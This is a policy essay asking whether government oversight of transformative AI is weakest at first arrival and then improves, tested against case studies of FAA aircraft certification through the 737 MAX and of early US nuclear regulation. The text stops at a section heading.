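# Government oversight when transformative AI first arrives: whether it starts weak and whether it improves

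## The claim, the opposing view and how to test them

Governments control dangerous technologies such as steam boilers, medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors with laws, licences, inspectors and courts, which they usually set up some time after the technology came into use. Public oversight of advanced artificial intelligence is much newer, and the government bodies that specialise in examining the most capable AI models date from 2023 or later. Much of the writing on AI risk assumes that this oversight will be weakest when the most consequential systems first appear and will improve once governments have some experience of them. That would make the first months or years the hard part. But if the assumption is wrong, a society could get through that period and then find its institutions less able to govern AI than they were at the start.

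Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, uses nearly the same definition. First arrival is the months or years in which developers build the first such systems and people put them to use. Observers disagree about whether 2026 is already part of that period. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models at a given time. A testing institute is a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, that evaluates advanced models. State capacity is a government's ability to find out what is happening, decide what to do about it and enforce the decision. It depends on staff, money, information and legal powers.

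### The argument in four steps

The claim that oversight starts weak and improves has four steps, any of which could be false even if the others are true. First, AI capabilities arrive before anyone understands the harms they bring. Second, laws and expert teams take a long time to build. Third, governments usually act only after harm is visible. Fourth, oversight is therefore weakest when transformative AI first arrives, and it improves as harms become visible, officials learn the subject and legislators fix their first attempts.

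David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known version of the first step in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Genus and Stirling (2018) quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge argues that while a technology is young and society could still steer it, nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Early on, many effects are hard to foresee because they depend on products, habits and businesses that do not exist yet. Once these exist, the people who depend on them resist change, which makes the technology harder to control.

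Early ignorance may go deeper than usual with AI because, as Winter and Bullock point out, a model can have capabilities that even its makers do not know about at first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, explains it as a choice between acting early with badly aimed rules and waiting for evidence while people come to harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that premature regulation can lock in early designs and stifle experimentation, so some of the initial weakness in oversight may be deliberate and sensible.

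Collingridge's dilemma only partly supports the claim, though. Knowledge about a technology is poor early on and gets better, but the power to act on that knowledge shrinks as the technology becomes entrenched. For oversight to improve, officials have to learn faster than companies and customers become committed to the technology. Collingridge did not think this hopeless. Genus and Stirling list remedies he proposed for use before the harm is clear, including keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance tolerates error, managing entrenchment and making experts less dogmatic.

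The second step concerns lead time, the time between deciding to create a power, team or rule and having it working. Long lead times produce regulatory lag, the time between a technology creating a risk and a government being able to act on it. Legal scholars also call this the pacing problem, which *The Moral Check* (2026) traces to Collingridge and to work by Gary Marchant and colleagues in 2011. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the capabilities of the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. The report also shows how a rule can become outdated in the meantime. Some governments decide which models need special risk management by how much computing was used to train them. Developers have since found ways to raise performance by using more computing when the model is running,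 and a threshold that counts only training misses that gain.

A government may be quick at one part of oversight and slow at another, so it helps to divide the lag into parts. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other physical machines, separates an observational lag (authorities find out late), an institutional lag (they respond late) and a distributive lag (the gains and losses take time to even out). Hiring more inspectors would do little for an agency whose main problem is that companies don't have to give it any information.

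Winter and Bullock make the second step one of the four premises of their essay, which urges governments to build capacity now and hold off on heavy rules. They argue that the institutions needed to govern transformative AI will take years to create, because governments have to recruit people with scarce skills, set up secure places to test models and exchange information, and write legal powers that are both flexible and lawful. A government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late for a measured response. They add that people are bad at reacting to exponential growth, citing the International Energy Agency, which for more than a decade kept forecasting that solar power would level off or decline while it grew by roughly 25% a year. Since the premise is about how long institutions take to build, it can be tested against the records of actual agencies.

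On the third step, Chatham House, the London policy institute, observes that international governance regimes have rarely come from foresight alone. Experts had long understood the risks of reactor accidents and fragile banks. But international nuclear safety norms and transparency duties came only after the Chernobyl disaster, and stronger capital requirements only after the 2008 financial crisis, because each failure overcame political resistance.

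*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests Collingridge's dilemma against later experience, describes an exception. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together in the laboratory, might spread catastrophically if it escaped. Although nobody had been harmed, research stopped under a moratorium while experts assessed the danger, and it resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The article attributes the quick response to public agencies, which funded much of the science and could attach conditions to the money, and to the small network of researchers, who knew each other. Frontier AI developers are private companies spending mostly private money, so governments cannot rely on funding conditions to control them.

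The same article has the best evidence for the last step, that oversight improves. It finds that in most of the environmental successes of the past forty years, regulation lagged and then caught up. People who wanted controls often lost the first round or two, then won because the growing scale of the activity made the harm harder to dismiss and engineers showed that the controls worked at a moderate cost. Estimated deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States fell from 23,600 a year in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) draws the general lesson that institutions are often slow but eventually adapt.

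The article itself gives reasons to doubt how far this applies to AI. Catching up late counts as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. The successes also involved substances such as soot and lead, which did harm through familiar mechanisms that chemists and doctors could measure. Where the mechanism was new, as with the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer, control came more slowly and after more dispute. The article puts AI in a still harder group, with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. These fields have loose boundaries and one name covers many activities, so rules cover the wrong activities or developers avoid them by making small changes.

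### How oversight could get worse

The opposing view accepts that governments will know more later but holds that other things will go wrong at the same time. Its oldest version concerns regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

The American political scientist Marver Bernstein described this process as a life cycle in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), a study of federal agencies such as the one that regulated the railroads. Public anger at some abuse builds, often for many years, until the legislature creates a commission. The young commission is vigorous and even crusading, though its staff lack experience and no court has yet tested its powers. Then the public and the politicians lose interest. The mature commission deals almost entirely with the companies it regulates and gradually comes to see their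 prosperity as part of its job. In old age it mostly defends existing firms and practices.

The economist George Stigler's theory did not include an early period of vigorous regulation. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), he argued that industries seek regulation because the state can give them subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitutes and control over prices. A rule matters a great deal to a company in a small industry and very little to a voter, so only the companies organise. Stigler looked for this effect in US states' limits on truck weights and in occupational licensing.

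Bernstein's account implies that an AI regulator would start out zealous and lose its zeal, while Stigler's implies that the first statute may already suit the largest developers. Bernstein's life cycle is compatible with part of the claim it seems to contradict, because a regulator's staff can know more about the companies each year and still press them less. However, both men wrote mainly about regulators that controlled prices and entry to a market. A safety agency has a reason to stay vigilant that a rate-setting commission lacks, since people blame it for accidents.

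*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, offers a newer argument, about why states as a whole serve their populations. It argues that they do so partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fill armies, and people who can withdraw their labour can bargain. If AI did most of that work, tax revenue would come from AI companies and their machines, and a government could administer and police a country with the cooperation of few people. Elections and courts might remain in place but face less pressure to respond to the public. Political scientists have described something similar in states that depend on oil revenue. On this view, a government could become very capable, with excellent information and ample staff, yet serve the public no better because it uses that capacity for other purposes. The argument is hard to test on today's agencies because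 it describes a long-run tendency that would require AI to replace human labour on a large scale.

Oversight could also go wrong through emergency politics, in which a government responds to a shock with exceptional measures, less deliberation and weaker checks than usual. This starts from the same events that Chatham House credits with producing reform. A disaster makes action possible, and what follows depends on what the government has already prepared. Winter and Bullock fear that an unprepared government would write clumsy and overly harsh rules that hurt the industry without helping the public. They cite a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that Washington will suddenly realise the urgency and put together a vast government-run AI project. They compare this to a student working through the night before an exam. *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared*,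 an April 2026 opinion article in The Progressive, complains that the state laws nearest to the problem are designed for continuing oversight, and that nobody had proposed legislation, institutions or protocols for the crisis itself.

The simplest mechanism is outpacing, in which oversight improves in absolute terms but AI improves faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and a co-author, calls the underlying condition "asymmetric acceleration", meaning that technology speeds up but human deliberation and institutions do not speed up to match. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build more capable successors.

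This has already happened on a small scale to city taxi commissions. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). As passengers switched, much of the practical governance of the trade moved from a public commission to the companies that run the ride-hailing apps. The essay extends this into a scenario for the 2030s, in which Congress and the White House regulate frontier developers and the most powerful models have to pass safety evaluations, but the state still falls behind. Economic activity outgrows what agencies can track, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, tax audits dwindle, and enforcement agencies police only a sliver of what the law assigns to them. The scenario is speculative, but it clearly describes how a government could lose control even while regulating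 more.

*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) put successive rounds of questions to experts on European AI policy, and 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. The published percentages are consistent with a panel of about 22 people, so the figure shows little more than informed opinion in one region. One participant called the idea that regulation lags behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true".

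### Capacity relative to the work

Whether AI outpaces government oversight depends on relative capacity, which is the state's capacity compared with what the state has to oversee. Relative capacity can fall even while staff and budgets grow, as a hypothetical numerical example shows.

Whether hiring increases a regulator's capacity relative to its work depends on how fast the work grows. Suppose a regulator has 40 evaluators and 40 evaluations to carry out each year, and it doubles its staff to 80 in twelve months, which few public bodies manage. If the work doubles every four months, it reaches 320 evaluations a year later, and the regulator has a quarter of an evaluator for each, down from one. If the work doubles only every two years, it reaches about 57 evaluations, and the regulator has 1.4 evaluators for each.

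| The work doubles every | Evaluators after one year | Evaluations after one year | Relative capacity (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 80 | 320 | 0.25 |
| 12 months | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 24 months | 80 | 57 | 1.41 |

If capacity doubles every *a* months and the work doubles every *b* months, relative capacity changes by a factor of 2^(*t*/*a* − *t*/*b*) after *t* months. It rises when *a* is smaller than *b* and falls when *a* is larger, whatever the starting level. If the work doubles every four months, the invented regulator would need 320 evaluators after one year and 2,560 after two to keep its relative capacity constant.

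Hiring delays make the fast case worse. If the regulator decides today to double its staff and the recruits start in eighteen months, the work will by then have grown nearly 23-fold, to about 905 evaluations, or about eleven for each of the 80 staff.

Real oversight is less mechanical than this. The work need not grow as fast as the models improve, because there are only a few frontier developers and one good examination may cover a whole family of models. Evaluators can also use AI to get through more work. The law can shift some of the work to companies. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called for risk assessments that put the burden of proof on developers. Officials now have to build their own case, and letting them check a company's case instead could help more than doubling their staff.

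The gap between AI capabilities and oversight is also hard to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define it as the consequential capabilities of AI at a given time minus the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand and restrain them. They note that neither quantity has an agreed scale, that a widening gap may still leave a safe margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. The gap can even widen while control grows relative to capability. If capability goes from 10 to 14 on some scale and control from 5 to 8, the gap widens from 5 to 6, but control rises from 50% to 57% of capability. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a forum post, argues more broadly that claims of a widening gap are hard to check because there is no agreed definition of adequate regulation.

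These difficulties rule out a precise index of relative capacity, but we can still observe a good deal, such as how many of the important models a testing institute examined before release, how long each examination took, and whether both figures improved from one year to the next. The claim that oversight improves after first arrival is true only if relative capacity rises. Budgets, staff and the number of statutes can all grow whether relative capacity rises or falls.

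### Two reasons to expect little lag

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in 2023 that society was not ignoring the risks of AI. He cited several recent events, including President Biden's executive order on AI, a British summit on AI safety, a statement by leading AI scientists that warned of human extinction, a hearing in Congress and an open letter that called for a pause in building larger models. These came when AI had done little harm and had barely affected the economy. If he was right, the third step of the claim is false, because governments had reacted to visible capability without waiting for visible damage. Barnett expected capabilities to grow continuously over years, and rules to become stricter and broader as they did. He gave a 60 to 90% probability that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception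 in the most powerful models. He worried that the rules would be hasty and badly designed.

The executive order is a fair test of his argument, because he relied on it. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained models above a very high computing threshold and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Progressive counts the revocation as one of several steps backward, along with proposals to cut the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes technical standards, and a White House framework of 20 March 2026 that favoured preemption, the overriding of state laws by a national one. Meanwhile, California and New York went the other way, passing laws that, as Winter and Bullock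 note, require frontier developers to publish their policies for catastrophic risks.

So the forecast has a mixed record. Models became more capable between 2023 and 2025, but the main federal instrument, an executive order, disappeared because of an election. A forecast that regulation will increase steadily with capability doesn't account for elections. An executive order is also the easiest kind of rule to undo, since the next president can cancel it with a signature. Barnett's lesser point, that politicians would pay attention before a catastrophe, has held up better, and it is too early to judge his forecast for 2035.

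In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, gave a reason to doubt that attention turns into action. He begins with an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three students neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. People looked to each other for signs of alarm while trying to appear calm.

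Yudkowsky argues that no event will act as a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence, AI with the breadth of human ability. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when it rings because it creates common knowledge: everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for getting up. If no event will do the same for artificial general intelligence, he reasons, waiting for one before preparing means never preparing.

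Contrary to Barnett, this view predicts that people will look uneasily to one another but coordinate little. The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes this pattern in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* According to the site, policymakers assume the companies have the problem under control, while people in the companies assume regulation will fix it. One example is Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "pretty high" and expected humanity to rally as the risk rose. In the site's judgement, governments had made no serious response as of August 2025.

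The events of 2023 count against the strict form of Yudkowsky's argument, because governments acted without a fire alarm. What happened to the executive order counts against Barnett, because some governments later pulled back. A room of strangers is also a loose model of a state, which employs people to look for smoke and can write down in advance what they must do when they see it. A reader commented on the essay that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, so training may matter more than the clarity of the signal. Xavier proposes something like a drill for governments, with triggers fixed beforehand so that a given capability or pattern of incidents automatically brings independent review, stricter access or suspension.

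The other argument for expecting little lag concerns how technology spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI changes the world more slowly than it advances in the laboratory. Researchers find a method and companies turn it into products, but people and organisations are slow to adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the building and the work around them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, and existing safety rules help keep it slow. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that societies will mostly have time to notice problems and respond, and they favour policies that build resilience over policies aimed at a sudden superintelligence.

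Applied to the invented regulator, their claim is that oversight work doubles far more slowly than model capabilities. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, reach a related conclusion by a different argument. They say slower growth in capabilities would give governments time to adapt and to learn from leading countries. They do not assume that growth will be slow, and they warn that the technical information reaching many governments may be months or even years out of date.

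The argument from slow diffusion is persuasive for harms that need wide adoption, such as mass unemployment or bad medical decisions at scale. It applies much less to the risks from a few skilled attackers misusing a model, or from a developer using a model internally to build the next one, because neither requires wide adoption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a small number of general-purpose models already underlie many applications across sectors and countries. An update to one of these models can reach all those users without any of them deciding to adopt something new. The lag to expect therefore depends on which harm an overseer is trying to prevent.

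### Five questions for every case

Transformative AI will arrive only once, so the evidence has to come from other cases. Three are from earlier history: the certification of aircraft, the control of nuclear energy and the response to COVID-19. Five are from the governance of AI up to 2026: the European Union's AI Act, the British and American testing institutes, the incidents and emergency measures of 2026, the laws that American states and Congress wrote against a short deadline, and the industry's influence on American rules. The ninth case covers proposals to build capacity in advance. None of the cases closely matches transformative AI, and the older ones are a biased sample, because an agency that survived long enough to have a history probably did some things right. Asking the same questions about each case at least makes it harder to pick only the convenient facts.

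1. What did the overseer know? This covers what officials understood about the technology and whether they had their own means of finding out, or relied on what companies chose to tell them. If Collingridge is right, the answer should be poor at the start and better later.

2. What could it legally do? Some bodies can demand documents, forbid a release or impose a fine, and others can only ask. An overseer that knows of a danger and has no power to act on it is in a different predicament from one that has the power and does not know.

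3. What staff and money did it have? The number means little until it stands next to the number of products, companies or sites to oversee, and next to what the industry spends on the same expertise.

4. How long did it take to act? The clock starts when the risk appears and stops when a measure takes effect, with the date on which officials first noticed the risk in between. This is the question that tests Winter and Bullock's premise, and it also shows whether a quick response came from machinery that already existed or from improvisation.

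5. Was it stronger or weaker afterward? The comparison has to be with what there was to oversee by then, and it has to reach some years past the first shock, since a regulator that gained money and powers after a disaster may have lost them again, or may have come to use them on the industry's behalf.

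## Aircraft certification in the United States, from 1926 to the 737 MAX

The United States has regulated civil aviation for a century. Regulation started late, improved, and then lost part of that improvement. The current regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), must certify that a new aircraft design meets federal safety standards before the manufacturer can sell it in the country.

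### The years before the Air Commerce Act

For more than twenty-two years after the Wright brothers' first powered flights in December 1903, no federal organisation was responsible for regulating civil flying. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. According to the FAA, aviation industry leaders urged him to sign it because they believed aircraft would never reach their full commercial potential without federal action.

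The *Air Commerce Act* (1926) let the Secretary of Commerce license pilots, issue airworthiness certificates for aircraft and their major components, and investigate accidents. He could also lay out airways and operate navigation aids along them. But the act also required him to foster air commerce, so the same official had to promote the industry and regulate it.

The new office started quickly. William MacCracken, the first federal aviation regulator, took office twelve weeks after the signing. He received the first federal pilot's licence on 6 April 1927, within eleven months of the signing. Nearly all of the regulatory lag therefore came before Congress acted. This quick start is only weak evidence against Winter and Bullock's premise that institutions take years to build, because licensing a pilot is much easier than judging whether an engine or a wing will fail.

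Congress later amended the act to strengthen the regulator's ability to gather information. The department could now research aircraft and engines as well as navigation aids, and the Secretary could designate any of its officers or employees to investigate an accident.

### The Grand Canyon collision and the 1958 act

On 30 June 1956, a Trans World Airlines airliner and a United Air Lines airliner collided above the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both crews were flying under visual flight rules, which relied on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. According to the FAA's history of the period, American air traffic had more than doubled since the end of the Second World War, yet little had been done about the risk of midair collisions. The regulator's capacity had probably been falling relative to air traffic for a decade.

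The search for a remedy began before the collision. According to *Air Law*, a law review note on the 1958 act, several study groups had already worked on air safety when President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis in February 1956, four months before the accident, to plan aviation facilities. Curtis reported in May 1957 and proposed an independent aviation agency by 1959. Even then, in the note's judgement, it took several major air tragedies to persuade Congress that the need was immediate. Two more midair collisions, both between civil and military aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958.

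Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill on 21 May 1958, and Eisenhower signed it on 23 August. It moved quickly partly because experts had already worked out what kind of agency to create. But the law came almost twenty-six months after the Grand Canyon collision.

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 created the Federal Aviation Agency, which later became the Federal Aviation Administration. According to Harris's *Federal Aviation Act (1958)*, the agency could regulate airline safety and control both civilian and military use of the airspace. The collisions of 1958 had shown why one body needed authority over both. However, the act's long title still combined the "regulation and promotion" of civil aviation, as the 1926 law had.

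Regulators could learn in this way because no single crash threatened society as a whole. A crash killed a limited number of people and left investigators wreckage to examine and witnesses to interview. The rest of the industry kept flying, and the government could apply the lesson to every other aircraft. By the FAA's figures, deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in the two decades before 2018. Better technology and training contributed too, so the decline is only indirect evidence of the regulator's capacity.

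Learning from accidents also has a drawback, because success leaves fewer accidents to learn from. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure conducted the main congressional inquiry into the 737 MAX. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), concluded that the airlines' safety record had made both the FAA and Boeing complacent.

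### How manufacturers came to do the certifying

Before an aircraft is certified, the manufacturer has to show that its design complies with the rules, and the FAA has to determine that it does. The FAA's part requires people who can judge test results and engineering analyses, and federal law allows the agency to delegate much of this work to qualified people outside the government. It has done so for more than fifty years, and aviation authorities in other countries also delegate.

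The FAA delegates certification work partly because the people who know a new aircraft best are usually those who designed it, and aircraft have become steadily more complex. Another reason is the agency's workload. The aviation blog View from the Wing, in *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, defends delegation by arguing that the FAA cannot reproduce Boeing's technical organisation. It puts the agency's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. Delegation also spares the government the cost of competing for these specialists, since the manufacturer pays their salaries.

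Under the older system, the FAA itself appointed individual engineers to act for it. Some were company employees and others were independent consultants, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. One former Boeing engineer told the Seattle Times that these designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

In 2005 the FAA adopted a system called Organization Designation Authorization, which was fully in place by 2009. The agency now authorised companies, and an experienced one such as Boeing could appoint and manage its own representatives with little FAA involvement. The representatives also communicated with the FAA's specialists through company managers, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer. This saved the FAA time but ended many of the informal conversations in which an engineer might have mentioned a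 worry.

The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and to keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. In 2013, it delegated to Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks (32%) for the 737 MAX, an updated version of an airliner first certified in 1967. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks (87%).

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and six were senior engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, or more than sixty for each FAA engineer. The FAA asked a panel of aviation authorities to review the certification. The panel found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and that some of them were new engineers with little experience of airworthiness.

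Government auditors and unions had warned about this arrangement. In November 2011 the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, reported that the agency had not adequately trained its engineers for their enforcement duties under the new system. In 2015 the same office found that the FAA had no sound way to decide how many staff it needed, and that its inspections often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious hazards. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions told the agency that its planned reorganisation would probably reduce safety.

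### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In each case a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, a flight-control program that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on a reading from only one such sensor, although the aircraft carried two.

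A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance was also poorly suited to new technology in an old design. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737* (Gates, 2021) reports that the audit found the agency still had much to fix, even after its reforms since the crashes.

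Some of the missing information was already inside the agency. According to Insurance Journal (2020), citing an earlier inspector general's report, FAA flight-test staff knew that Boeing had extended the range of MCAS, but the FAA official who approved the changes told investigators that nobody had passed this on. More staff alone would not have fixed that problem.

Other information never left Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes four matters that Boeing's representatives knew about and did not properly bring to the FAA:

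- In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing record said that calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing later told the committee that its staff had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS.
- In 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that this broke no real requirement and made minor adjustments.
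- A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Several representatives knew of the test between 2015 and 2018.
- In 2017 a representative knew that a warning about disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the MAX fleet.

No rule specifically required the representatives to share the simulator result. A regulator that cannot watch everything depends on such rules, and on people who feel free to report problems. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

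The inquiries disagreed about how much of this to blame on the FAA's relationship with Boeing. The House report, which Democratic staff wrote, called it regulatory capture. It cited cases in which senior FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists in Boeing's favour, including one over the MAX's rudder cables. It also cited a survey of the FAA's safety staff in which 56% of respondents from the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff surveyed replied, so unhappy employees may be overrepresented. The Senate Commerce Committee, whose Republican chairman ordered a separate investigation, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was re-examining the MAX after the crashes.

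A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation took a milder view. The experts it asked all said that the FAA would not have examined the MAX more rigorously as an entirely new aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because treating the aircraft as an update had exempted it from many newer safety rules. The panel of aviation authorities gave critics of delegation some support when it found that the FAA could not independently assess Boeing's work on MCAS. Drawing on the panel's review, the House committee concluded that fully informed FAA specialists would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower other flight controls.

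### The 2020 law and the return of delegation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, almost twenty-six months after the Lion Air crash. Congress had taken about as long to legislate after the Grand Canyon collision. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about new airliners to the FAA, which addresses the gap the simulator test exposed. It also lets the agency impose larger fines on companies that put undue pressure on their representatives, as Fierce Sensors reports in *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

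Earlier penalties had been small. Under a settlement in 2015, Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. This followed a period in which its gross profits exceeded $80 billion. The FAA could punish the company, but the amounts gave Boeing little financial reason to change.

The law left delegation in place, but the FAA has taken back the final check on each finished aircraft, which is separate from approval of the design. It began issuing the resulting airworthiness certificates itself for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of a MAX in flight and exposed poor workmanship in Boeing's factories. The FAA then capped MAX production, and according to Fortune (2025) it sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024.

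The FAA returned the work to Boeing in stages. In May 2025 it renewed the company's general authorisation for three years. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors alternated weeks issuing certificates for some aircraft. The FAA (2026) reported that the two had made comparable quality findings over eight months, and it let Boeing resume certifying all new MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026.

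The alternating weeks gave the FAA its own results to compare with Boeing's, which is much better evidence than a company's assurances. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own. The comparison also covered finished aircraft, whereas the MCAS failure was in assessing a design. On design assessment, the inspector general's office still lists two of the fourteen recommendations from its 2021 audit as open, including one to update the rule on fitting new technology into existing aircraft. The FAA has continued to approve new versions of the MAX, most recently the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. That approval triggered new safety requirements across the whole MAX fleet (Ryan 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

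### Improvement, decline and partial repair

The first half of this history supports the claim that oversight improves after a technology arrives. The government went from having no aviation regulator to licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, investigating crashes and controlling the airspace. But this took almost fifty-five years from the first flights to the 1958 act, and the country could wait that long because no single accident threatened more than the people in or near the aircraft. Even with the MAX, the FAA properly understood MCAS only after one crash, and a second followed within five months. Learning from accidents fails if the first one is too large to recover from, or if the same fault causes another before anyone can correct it.

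The later history fits the opposing view, though not every version of it. The FAA kept its legal power to examine a design or refuse a certificate, but it lost independent knowledge as Boeing employees took over more of the judgement. The decline resembles the old age in Bernstein's life cycle of agencies, but it began partly because the technology outpaced the agency. Aircraft grew more complex, and the FAA had too few specialists, so it relied on the industry's. That arrangement made the agency easier to influence and gave it fewer chances to notice what it was missing.

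The FAA's response since 2019 suggests that such a decline need not be permanent. The agency took work back from Boeing, a powerful company, and kept some of it for almost seven years. But it did so only after 346 people had died. View from the Wing recounts that FAA officials tried to return the final checks to Boeing as early as August 2023. The inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and, for the 787, had relied on only three inspections. The door-panel accident five months later halted the attempt.

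## Nuclear energy in the United States, from the Manhattan Project to 2026

When nuclear technology arrived in 1945, the federal government already controlled the laboratories and most of the expertise, because the Army's Manhattan Project had built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. By contrast, Americans flew aircraft for more than twenty years before the federal government regulated them. Nuclear energy is therefore the strongest historical counterexample to the claim that oversight starts weak. But the government's expertise did not produce reliable oversight, because for twenty years one commission both promoted nuclear power and decided whether it was safe.

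### From a state monopoly to private reactors

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up a federally conducted research programme and put fissionable material, the fuel for bombs and reactors, under government control. It created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency led by five commissioners. The AEC took over the Army's entire atomic programme, and the government was to own all fissionable material, including any produced later, according to *Nuclear Power*, a law review article on liability for nuclear accidents. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) calls the result a virtual government monopoly. The act did not allow commercial use of atomic energy, and its secrecy rules kept companies from seeing the technical data they would have needed.

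Cold War rivalry helped create the monopoly and then ended it. By 1953 officials feared that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power, and one commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technical data to private firms and made a commercial nuclear industry a national goal. It also gave the AEC responsibility for building weapons, encouraging commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards.

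The AEC had run its own test reactors, but its staff still knew little about how radiation affected reactor materials or how well steel would hold up under stress in a reactor. Collingridge's point about early ignorance applied even to a government that had built the technology. Companies were also slow to invest. Walker and Wellock find that the AEC took safety seriously but considered industrial growth more urgent.

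In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC's chairman told Congress in June that he intended to be at the groundbreaking, and the AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan the committee's report. In August the AEC voted three to one for a conditional permit, which left the safety questions for later.

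Angry members of Congress had their staff study whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. The staff advised against a split, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress chose smaller reforms, giving the safeguards committee a basis in law, making its licensing reports public and requiring hearings on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these measures but accepted them because their sponsor had attached them to a bill the agency badly wanted, which provided $500 million of government insurance against nuclear accidents.

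### The hearings on emergency cooling

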